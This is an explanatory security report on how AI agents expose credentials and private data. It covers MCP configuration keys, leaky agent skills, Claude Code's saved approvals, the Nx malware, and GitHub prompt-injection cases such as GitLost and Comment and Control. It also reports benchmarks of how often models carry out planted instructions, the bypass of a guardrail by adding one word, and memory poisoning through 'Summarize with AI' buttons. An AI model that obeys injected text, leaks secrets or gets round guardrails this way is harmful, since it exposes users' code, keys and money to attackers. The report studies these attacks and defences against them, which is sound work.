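A developer who wants an agent to query a database, search the web and change code on GitHub will usually give it a database password, a search key and a GitHub token. For an MCP server, the developer often pastes these credentials into a configuration file, and the server receives them as environment variables, which are named values that a program gets when it starts. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) lists several ways these plain-text credentials can leak. Malware can search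 the predictable places where they are stored, a flaw in unrelated software can let an outsider read files, and automatic backups can copy the credentials to the cloud.

An agent also gets keys that nobody meant to give it. A program normally inherits the environment variables of the program that starts it, including any cloud keys the developer loaded for a different job. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as ambient authority, meaning that an installed skill has all the privileges of the program that runs it, without anyone approving its use of each credential.

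According to GitGuardian (2026), a security firm that looks for leaked secrets, a flaw in the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer made it start any MCP server that a project's files specified, without asking the developer. If the project was malicious, the attacker's server started with access to the developer's live Amazon cloud keys. Wiz disclosed the flaw in June 2026, and Amazon has fixed it.

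Inherited keys can leak without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords.

### The study of 17,022 skills

Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of all 170,226 current and past skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. They drew a random sample of 10%, or 17,022 skills, and narrowed it down in four steps:

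1. They searched each skill's instructions and code for words and patterns associated with credentials. This ruled out 8,343 skills.
2. They looked automatically for instructions that involved handling a credential or contained manipulative language, and for code that passed a credential to a log, a file or the network. This left 3,156 skills.
3. They ran each remaining skill in an isolated environment with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code and fake credentials, which carried markers so that the researchers could trace any leak. Each skill had three ordinary runs and three in which the material it read contained a planted instruction. In these tests 1,427 skills behaved suspiciously.
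4. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what its description promised. They cleared 907 skills, which had sent credentials only where their stated job required.

The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 issues between them. The reviewers attributed the issues in 437 skills to carelessness and judged the other 83 skills malicious. The true share of leaky skills on SkillsMP may be higher, because the detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could lose track of a secret once the code copied it to another variable. Other marketplaces may have different rates.

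In 397 of the 520 skills, or 76.3%, the leak depended on the instructions and the code together. For example, a skill's instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function, which then forwards it to an address that the description never mentions. Someone reading only the instructions would see a normal request for a key, while someone reading only the code would see a function sending data over the network, as many legitimate skills do. The code alone revealed the leak in 107 skills, and the instructions alone revealed it in 16.

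The 76.3% figure partly follows from the study's definition of a leak. Chen and colleagues count a leak when a credential goes somewhere that the skill's stated purpose neither declares nor requires, so identifying one requires reading that purpose. Scanning code is still useful. In the second step, code analysis alone picked out 2,847 of the 3,156 candidates. A code scanner can find a suspicious transfer but often can't determine whether the user agreed to it.

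The study also claims that 92.5% of the affected skills are exploitable during routine execution, but not all of these leak whenever somebody uses them. The researchers classed 237 of the 520 affected skills as behaving normally in ordinary runs and exposing a credential only when they met a planted instruction.

### From a log line to the model's context

Developers often print a value to the screen to check that their code works, then forget to remove the line before publishing. This does little harm in ordinary programming, but it accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in skills that leaked secrets through carelessness.

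A token printed on a developer's screen scrolls out of view, but when an agent runs the same code, the software around the model adds whatever the program prints to the model's context. The model can then see the token at every later step, though the application would otherwise have kept it from the model. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens after the first one expires.

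A secret in the agent's context can spread further. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages among the places where copies can end up. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that scanners built to search stored code would miss a secret that appears briefly during a run and never reaches a file. Chen and colleagues recommend removing recognisable credentials from a program's output before the output enters the context.

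The published files of 107 skills contained credentials, and some of these skills also leaked credentials through logging. After the researchers reported the published credentials, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases, but the same credentials survived in more than 50 independent copies of the code. The owner of a published key therefore has to cancel it, not just delete it. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI assistance in the code's change history. Chen and colleagues suspect that coding assistants spread the practice of including credentials in code, but they give no comparable figure for skills without this fault, so the evidence for a link is only suggestive.

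### What the counts of tool servers measure

The most widely cited figures on MCP servers come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study of 5,205 GitHub repositories by the security firm Astrix. It found that 88% of servers needed credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which tend to stay valid for a long time. Only 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

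These figures come from a language model's reading of what developers wrote in each repository's README file. Nobody checked the code or the running servers. About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000 servers. The model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. Even if all of those used OAuth, static keys would still be more common, at 53% compared with about 35%.

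*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used static keys. This doesn't show that OAuth use rose from Skverer's earlier figure of 8.5%, because Zhou and colleagues looked at what a server requires from the agents that connect to it, while Skverer looked at the credentials a server needs to do its work, often to get into another service.

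Many of the open servers may hold little of value. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random selection were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. They also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers in a smaller sample had no OAuth.

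Some of the keys for these servers have already leaked. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. GitGuardian largely blames popular setup guides whose instructions include pasting keys into those files. Google API keys were the most common valid secrets, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings.

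This is a small part of an old problem. GitGuardian found more than 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, over a thousand times as many. Of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked four years later.

### Passwords in saved approvals

Coding assistants have also created a new place where secrets are stored. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command, and the user can tell it not to ask again. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, explains that Claude Code then saves the approved command word for word in the project's folder, including any database password it contains. Anyone who later publishes the folder may publish the password with it.

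In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported 2,539 secrets of this general kind in 1,994 public repositories. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of the approvals file and found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of them. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the other 1,160 were in older versions of the files, shared settings and saved conversations with agents. Apiiro didn't try the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked.

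About 1% of the files contained a secret, but the risk grew with use. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of the smallest files. Apiiro saw the same behaviour with recent models, because the problem comes from how the program saves approvals. Apiiro examined 16 coding assistants and found that only Claude Code saved commands this way by default. The head of Claude Code said Anthropic was considering a feature to remove secrets from the saved commands.

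An earlier scan, described in TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), did check for live credentials. It covered about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and found the approvals file in 428, 30 of which exposed credentials that worked.

### The Nx packages

In August 2025 attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. The malicious code collected secrets from developers' computers, including environment variables and tokens, then published them in a new public repository under each victim's GitHub account.

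GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) reports 2,349 distinct secrets found in 1,079 repositories. It calls these 1,079 compromised systems, but some victims had more than one repository. About half of the secrets were still valid when GitGuardian checked.

The malware also instructed any AI assistant it found on the computer, whether Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, to list files that might contain something valuable. According to GitGuardian, the malware tried this on 366 systems and got the list from only 95. Many assistants refused, and some explained that the request looked like credential theft. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* also describes assistants that failed for other reasons, such as running out of credit or searching only Nx's own folder.

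The assistants contributed little to the theft. Wiz found that they helped extract data in under a quarter of cases, and that the roughly 20,000 files taken contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets. Conventional code took most of the credentials. The attackers used the assistants for their access to the user's files, and a map that records only what an agent can reach would treat them the same way.

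The attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them. The Drift theft followed the same pattern, with a stolen credential giving access to support tickets that contained more credentials.

Most victims were slow to cancel their leaked GitHub tokens. Almost 90% of the tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the first repositories. Wiz found that the share fell to about 5% after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk.

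### Four questions about stored secrets

| | Taken or written? | Would a list of reachable systems have shown the loss? | Would revoking access have ended the harm? | Would an ordinary node have captured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in tool settings | Taken, or published by mistake | Yes, the services they open | Yes, for further use | Yes, a secret in a file |
| Passwords in saved approvals | Published by mistake | Only if the list includes every system the agent has used | Only once the owner finds and changes each password | Yes, a secret in a file |
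| Keys inherited from the user's environment | Taken | Often not | Only if the owner also cancels the user's own keys | Yes, secrets on the user's computer |
| Secrets printed into the context | Exposed to the model, and open to theft from there | Yes, the services they open | Yes, for further use | Yes for a saved transcript, less clearly for a live context |

Keys that an agent inherits from the developer's environment cause the most trouble when listing the systems it can reach. A team that lists only the services it connected to the agent will miss a cloud account whose keys were in that environment. The team can correct the list, without adding a new kind of node to the map, by searching the computer with a tool such as AIHound, a scanner that looks for secrets stored by AI tools.

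The live context is a harder case, because a secret can enter it during a run and disappear afterwards. But security teams already know that attackers can steal passwords from a running program's memory, and a node for the running agent, with the secret attached, would cover this case too. The secret gets out differently, since an attacker may only need to put text in front of the agent, but the sceptic's extra edge already covers that.

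### Short-lived tokens, vaults and hardware keys

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. GitGuardian warns that attackers can start using leaked credentials within hours, so tokens would have to expire very quickly to stop an attack like Nx. Short lifetimes also help little if a refresh token leaks too, as it did in the Google Workspace skill.

Astrix published a free tool that keeps an MCP server's key out of plain-text files on disk. When the server starts, the tool fetches the key from a vault and places it in the server's environment. The running server still holds the key, and any program it starts may inherit it. Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't reduce what the key permits or how long it stays valid.

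A stricter arrangement keeps the key out of the agent, as Composio's does, and has a proxy add it to each request. Kenney and colleagues tested a version made by their employer, the vendor Corvic AI, in September 2026. All 16 security checks passed. A request to GitHub succeeded, and the key did not appear in the agent's environment, the files they searched or requests to other addresses. Another connection failed because the proxy put the key in the wrong part of the request, but the failure exposed nothing.

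Sixteen checks by the product's own maker are a limited test, and the researchers themselves call such a vault necessary but not sufficient. They estimated that the vault lowered the risk from a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15 on their own 25-point scale, which is based on judgement rather than measurement. A key that permits deletion still does so when a proxy attaches it. A vendor's vault can also become a valuable target, as the Composio theft showed.

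Hardware can go further by making a key impossible to copy. In Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, the proposed design builds on passkeys, which are login keys that a person's device keeps and uses separately for each site. A program outside the agent would keep the agent's keys in the computer's security chip and use them to sign requests, as follows:

1. The user signs a mandate that limits which services the agent may use, what it may do there and for how long.
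2. When the agent asks for an action, the software that launched it identifies the service from the live connection. The model can't choose a different one.
3. The authenticator checks the action against the mandate and signs it. For riskier actions it first asks the user for approval, which can happen on a phone.
4. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key, so a copied token is useless by itself.

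Ganesan argues that this design would have blocked the Nx theft, because the malware would have found no credentials on the disk. Nobody has fully built it, so there are no measurements of its security, speed or ease of use. Services would also have to accept the new signatures. For those that don't, the authenticator would still have to obtain an ordinary token, though it would keep that token from the model.

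The design has weaknesses even in theory. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the chip for a signature, so the authenticator must rely on software checks that an attacker with administrator rights could defeat. Users may also tire of approval requests and stop reading them.

A key that can't be copied also doesn't prevent misuse through the agent. Suppose a mandate lets an agent read private code and post public comments. Text written by an attacker could cause the agent to copy the code into a comment, and the authenticator would sign both actions because the mandate allows them. Requiring the user to approve every public comment might stop this, but only if the user noticed the code in it. Ganesan accepts that an attacker who controls what the agent reads can still misuse any service the mandate permits.

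## Confused deputies: GitHub agents and framework defaults

The misuse of a program's own authority is a much older problem than AI agents. Norm Hardy named it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

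Hardy found it hard to say what the compiler should have done differently. Customers had good reasons to send output outside their own directories, so the compiler couldn't refuse every file there. The programmers couldn't have made it refuse the system directory by name, because that name didn't exist when they wrote the code.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* point out that the compiler had two sources of authority. It could write to the customer's files on the customer's behalf, and to the system's files in its own right. But when it asked the operating system to open a file, it gave only the file's name and had no way to specify which authority to use.

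Agent skills have the same ambient authority when they inherit a developer's cloud keys. A program with ambient authority only has to name an object and an operation, and the system allows the operation if the program's identity has permission.

According to GNU's *confused deputy*, the problem can arise when designation and authorisation are separate, so that one thing identifies the file and another grants the right to use it. A capability combines them in a reference to an object that also carries the right to use it and that a program can't forge. In a capability system, the customer would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and would have had no capability for the billing file to pass. Hardy had thought capabilities were "neat and tidy" but not necessary, and this incident changed his mind.

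Capabilities help an agent only if somebody keeps them narrow. An employee who wants a summary of one email thread could give a mail assistant a capability for that thread alone. But people use agents partly because agents can find things on their own, so they tend to grant access to the whole mailbox. An agent is also easier to misdirect than the compiler, which took the file name from the customer who ran it. An agent may take a name, or an entire new task, from any text it reads.

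### Two meanings of the term

Writers on agent security use "confused deputy" for two different situations. In the narrow sense, a logged-in user gets more from an agent than the user is entitled to. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. They write the condition as:

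(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

Here R is the set of permissions, s_user is the authenticated user who started the task, and s_target is whatever the agent accesses. The condition holds when the user lacks permission to access the target, but the agent has it and accesses the target at the user's request. Hardy's compiler meets this condition, and so can Copilot Studio agents that act with their maker's identity.

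In the wide sense of "confused deputy", outside text steers an agent working for someone else. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that injected content manipulates into serving an attacker: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes prompt injection as a confused-deputy variant in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. Siu and colleagues distinguish this situation from the narrow sense and call it indirect prompt injection.

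The two cases need different fixes. Limiting an agent to the permissions of the person asking prevents it from revealing salaries to an employee who isn't allowed to see them. That limit doesn't help when a mail assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, because the assistant is already using only the employee's permissions and the employee is allowed to read the mail.

It also affects who belongs on the map as a possible attacker. The narrow sense includes only people with access to the agent, whom a company can list, while the wide sense includes anyone whose text the agent might read. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two graphs for this reason. One shows who gave authority to whom, and the other shows where content came from and where it can go. A list of reachable systems covers only the first. An email inbox appears in both graphs, as something to protect and as a source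 of hostile instructions.

### Two agents that published private code

Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, or propose changes to the code through a pull request. An agent that helps maintain a public project therefore has to read text from strangers.

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how such text could expose private code. The security firm's researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones, and connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop to it through GitHub's MCP server. They hid instructions in an issue in the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and put information from them into a public pull request. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move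 to South America.

The attack did not use a bug in the MCP server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repositories because it was working under the user's account. According to Ganesan, the root cause was a single broad token that covered every repository the user could reach. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says that many users choose to always allow calls and stop checking them.

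Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells the product that enforces this rule. After reading an issue in the public repository, the agent could not open a private one. The rule would have stopped this leak without anyone having to recognise the hostile text, but it would also prevent legitimate work that involves two repositories.

In July 2026 the security firm Noma Labs demonstrated a similar leak, which it named GitLost, in GitHub Agentic Workflows. This feature lets a team describe a job in ordinary language for an agent to carry out through GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers opened an issue in a public repository, and the agent responded by copying a file from a private repository into a public comment. The attacker needed no login to the organisation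 and no programming skill. The attacker only had to open an issue, whereas in the MCP case an employee also had to ask the agent to look at the issues.

GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak. Its *Under the hood* (2026), published four months earlier, described isolation, constrained outputs and comprehensive logging for these workflows. However, these workflows ordinarily post comments, and limiting the types of output would not have helped if comments were allowed. GitHub also had guardrails against the request, but Noma got past them by adding one word. Noma said no code change could fix the problem and proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the warning when The Next Web reported on the case.

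News reports disagreed about who was at fault for the leak. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) called it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) described a misconfigured workflow. Both descriptions are fair. GitHub's guardrails failed, but the failure mattered only because somebody had let a workflow that read public issues also access private repositories.

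Whether GitLost is a confused deputy in the narrow sense or only in the wide sense depends on who counts as an authenticated user. The agent was working on the attacker's issue, so the attacker was arguably the person making the request, and the agent could read a repository that the attacker could not. This meets the narrow condition if anyone logged in to GitHub counts, but not if only members of the organisation do. GitHub could have prevented the leak by limiting the agent to what the issue's author was allowed to read. That limit would not have worked in the MCP case, where the owner of all the repositories made the request.

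A reach-only map works well in both cases, because the private repositories that leaked would have been on a correct list of what each agent could read. GitGuardian uses GitLost to argue for this view, saying that manipulation determines whether an incident starts and the agent's access determines how much damage follows.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which he developed with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Text in an issue, comment or pull request led an agent to find credentials in its own environment and reveal them through GitHub itself. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked on three agents that run in GitHub Actions: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and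 GitHub's Copilot Agent.

*GitInject* (2026), a paper on such attacks, explains why these agents are exposed. An agent in an automated build job has to read pull requests and issues from outsiders. It also holds a token for the repository, can run commands and can post public comments. The paper cites Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. GitLost and the MCP case had the same combination, but in Comment and Control the private data included the keys in the job's environment.

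In Guan's account, republished by ThreatCluster, the Gemini agent publicly posted the full key to its own model service, the Gemini API. Claude Code Security Review revealed credentials by reporting them as a security finding or in the job's log. The attack on Copilot got past three additional defences: environment filtering, secret scanning and network restrictions. But it required someone to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot, while the other two agents started automatically.

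The reach-only map doesn't fully cover these thefts. A team listing what a code-review agent can reach would include the repository but might easily leave out the account that pays for the model, because the agent doesn't read or change any company data there. A thief can use that account's key from another computer, without the agent, after the agent has finished its job. GitGuardian also makes this distinction, contrasting GitLost with a since-fixed flaw in Claude Code that could send a developer's Anthropic key to an attacker, giving access for as long as the key remained valid.

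The vendors' repairs left much of this exposure in place. All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one of the tools the attack used, and Google added more warnings to its agent's standing instructions. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan said the Anthropic attack would still work in principle with different text, though he did not try a full bypass after the change. In his view, the underlying problem is that powerful tools and secrets share an environment with untrusted text.

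Keeping the keys in a proxy outside the agent would prevent their theft, but an attacker could still misuse a service through the agent. Comment and Control would then be much like GitLost, and a list of the systems the agent can reach would describe the remaining exposure well.

### What agent frameworks check

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audits two framework families, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It examines what happens in specific versions of their public code after a model requests a tool and before the tool runs.

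By default, all three frameworks check which tools the agent may use, but not whether it may make a particular call with particular values. For example, a customer-service agent may have permission to issue refunds. A framework can confirm that the refund tool exists and that the amount is a number, but a refund to an attacker's account passes both checks. Mellafe Zuvic calls the check on tools "capability gating", though it has little to do with Hardy's capabilities. Gating makes a tool available to the agent, whereas one of Hardy's capabilities would give the agent the right to use one specific object.

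LangChain and LangGraph look up the requested tool by name, usually check the form of the input, and run the tool. Developers can add a step that requires human approval, but it is off by default. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If a model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports the error to the model and does not treat the request as a security event. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions, and developers can also use a Stripe key with limited permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and other details that the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may check more.

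Mellafe Zuvic tested the gap with a tool that changed a merchant's payout account in a mock payment system. The test used a fixed request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account, in place of output from a manipulated model. LangChain's default code carried out the request, and a companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex. The tests show how the frameworks handle a bad request, but not how often a model would make one.

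Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules. By default, none of the three frameworks confined a manipulated agent to its task. The protocol gave partial protection, mainly by tying each token to one server so that a thief can't reuse it at another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, but the overlap with the earlier audit makes their finding about LangGraph more credible.

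The frameworks' developers have a reasonable defence, because they write general libraries and can't know which refunds a particular shop has approved. The shop has to supply that rule. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report the gap as a security vulnerability. Still, a developer who sees a short list of approved tools may wrongly assume that it also limits what the agent can do with them.

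### How often models attempt an unauthorised action

The missing check matters only if models make unauthorised requests. In a companion benchmark, Mellafe Zuvic gave 27 models material with planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Two of the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, attempted it every time, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

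How the planted instruction described the action made a large difference for some models. In a separate set of tests, Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action in 2.7% of trials when the instruction was crude, and in 45.9% when it seemed to be part of the task. A company that tests its agent only with crude instructions could badly underestimate the risk. With Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the disguised instruction was instead less successful than the crude one in Spanish, though technical limits in that test make the result hard to interpret.

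The benchmark counted an attack as successful when the model requested the action or produced a planted marker, and all the tools ran in a sandbox that no real money or data could leave. In a real deployment, the request might still fail because the agent's key doesn't allow it, the payment service rejects it, or an employee refuses to approve it. The figure of 0.603 is therefore not the probability that a company loses money. But a framework with default settings would do nothing to stop the attempted action, so the company would depend entirely on those other controls.

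The gap between cheap and flagship models is also less certain than it appears from the two averages. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for it, and some flagship models had high rates. The cheaper group is defined by price and suitability for high-volume work, so the results don't show which models companies use. Some models were also old by 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Checking every call

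The obvious remedy is to check each request outside the model before a tool carries it out. Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate to do this. The company first writes a policy that lists the permitted tools, the approved values for sensitive fields and the maximum payment. ScopeGate refuses a request if it doesn't meet the policy or if the check itself fails.

In the payout test, ScopeGate blocked the change because the attacker's account was not on the list of verified accounts. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. Another model then attacked it for 40 rounds, using ScopeGate's reasons for refusal to improve its attempts, and ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorised requests. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate requests. These tests were small and run by the tool's own developer. They also revealed a flaw in an earlier version, which had accepted a value that wasn't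 a real number as a payment amount.

The policy has to come from a source the model can't influence. If an agent could add accounts to the verified list, the hostile text that changed the payment request could also change the list. The same problem would arise if an employee asked a model to prepare the list from documents an attacker could edit.

Checks of this kind can greatly reduce exposure. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases in which one agent passed part of its work to a second agent that an attacker then took over. With an ordinary token that carried all the first agent's permissions, the attacker could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. With a token limited to the assigned work, the attacker could perform an average of 1.5. That average depends on how small they made the assignments, so it doesn't predict exposure at a real company. More usefully, exposure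 no longer grew with the number of systems the company had connected.

### Permitted destinations that outsiders can read

Approved lists work well for bank accounts, because a company can know in advance which ones are right. They work less well for a public comment, where the destination may be legitimate and the harm lies in the text. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, published in October 2026, examine this limit in a system that applies capabilities to agents. DelegateGuard gives each agent a grant:

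G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

The grant names its holder (h) and purpose (p), the labels of the data the agent may handle (L), the operations it may perform (O) and the destinations it may send data to (S). It also records how many more times agents can delegate work (d) and whether anyone has revoked the grant (r). An agent that delegates work can pass on only permissions it already has. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant that came from it.

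Suppose one agent summarises a confidential contract and asks a second agent to format the summary. The second agent's grant lets it handle the contract text and send its work back to the user. If a clause hidden in the contract instructs it to send the text to an outside address, DelegateGuard blocks the transfer because that address isn't a permitted destination. DelegateGuard decides this outside the model, so the block holds even if the clause convinces the model.

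Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 45 attacks and 45 ordinary tasks across five kinds of office work. Without protection, 38 of the attacks leaked data. DelegateGuard reduced this to nine, and all the ordinary tasks still succeeded. The nine leaks came from the nine attacks on code review, none of which DelegateGuard stopped, because the agent there had permission to post comments that outsiders could read.

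They also prove that no monitor of this type can close the gap completely. Their result covers any monitor that considers who is acting, for what purpose, with which labelled data, through which operation, to which destination and under whose authority, but does not look at the content or quantity of the data. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a harmless comment that the monitor allows an agent to post in a public place.
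2. Replace the text with a secret, but keep the agent, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of authority the same.
3. The monitor doesn't examine the text or its length, so it can't distinguish the two comments and allows the second one too.
4. An outsider reads the secret.

The proof is short because the monitor receives the same information for both comments. It applies in practice only when the labels stay the same. If a company labels private code correctly and bars that label from public comments, a monitor can stop the leak without reading the text. In another test, DelegateGuard refused requests of this kind, in which an agent tried to send the wrong type of data to a permitted destination. But in the test of attacks that stayed within an agent's permissions, the agent declared its own labels and could leave one off.

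Labels are hard to apply reliably because a model can mix and reword material from many sources. A cautious system would give everything an agent writes the labels of everything it has read, but this would soon stop the agent from posting anything useful in public. Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session is a simple version of the same precaution and has the same drawback.

The other option is to inspect the content. Since August 2025, GitHub has checked for secrets such as API keys in data that agents send to or receive from public repositories through its MCP server (GitHub, 2025). This can stop an agent from posting a recognisable key, but a salary or a passage from a private document has no standard format for a scanner to detect. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, a monitor that searched all outgoing text for a known planted secret stopped every leak. It also blocked four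 of the five kinds of legitimate work, because those tasks required sending the confidential material to an authorised recipient. The researchers therefore recommend using a permission monitor for most requests and adding content checks where outsiders can read the result.

Even that arrangement depends on a sensible grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external address to the permitted destinations for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, compared with none under the narrow grant. DelegateGuard enforced its policy correctly, but the wider grant allowed the leak.

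### Four questions about confused deputies

The three GitHub cases are demonstrations by researchers, and the payout change took place in a mock system. The answers below describe what would have happened in a real attack.

| | Taken or written? | Would a list of reachable systems have shown the loss? | Would revoking access have ended the harm? | Would an ordinary node have captured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
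| GitHub MCP case | Neither, private data taken through the agent | Yes, the private repositories | No, copies remain | Yes, the repositories |
| GitLost | Neither, a private file taken through the agent | Yes, if the list covered every repository the workflow could read | No, copies remain | Yes, the repository |
| Comment and Control | Keys taken from the agent's environment | Only if the list covered every service the keys opened | Yes, for further use, once the owner cancels every exposed key | Yes, secrets in a build job |
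| Payout change | Neither, payments redirected through the agent | Yes, the payment account | No, the owner must also correct the payout account | Yes, the payment account |

Only Comment and Control took something from the agent itself, and a map with an ordinary node for each secret would have included it. These cases therefore give no support for a new kind of node. They do expose a weakness in lists, even complete ones. A correct list for the agent in the MCP case would have said that it could read private repositories and write to public ones. Both permissions are normal for a developer's assistant. The danger came from having them together in an agent that also read text from strangers:

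outside author → public issue → agent → private repository → agent → public pull request

An attack graph can show this path if it has nodes for the agent and the repositories, and edges for who can give the agent text to read and where the agent can publish. A team can then look for the easiest place to break the path. For example, it could let one agent read public issues without access to private code, and let another work on private code without permission to post in public. As long as neither agent could pass text to the other, this would remove the path from the outside author to the private code. A combined list of reachable systems would not show the change, because the two agents together could still reach the same repositories.

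## Poisoned memory in chat assistants and in Claude Code

Memory poisoning changes the agent itself, whereas the GitHub agents gave away private code and keys without being changed. In 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to add entries about themselves to the memory of chat assistants, without breaking into anything. The report supports treating memory as an asset, though it documents little actual harm. Cisco's researchers produced much worse behaviour by rewriting the memory of the coding assistant Claude Code, but they first had to get their own code to run on the user's computer. A sceptic can fairly object that such an attacker already controls the computer.

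### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some websites have a button that sends an article to the reader's chat assistant for a summary. The button links to the assistant, with a request written into the address, and clicking it puts that request in the assistant's input box. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies had added a request for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning and classifies it under MITRE's entry for poisoned memory.

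The request is hard for an assistant to reject because it arrives in the logged-in user's input box, where the user's own words would be. An application can label a stranger's email as outside text, but it has no similar way to identify outside text in that box. If the assistant saves the request, the note looks like a preference the user stated, and it can influence an answer weeks later. In a Microsoft demonstration, a fictional website appeared among an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source after a click.

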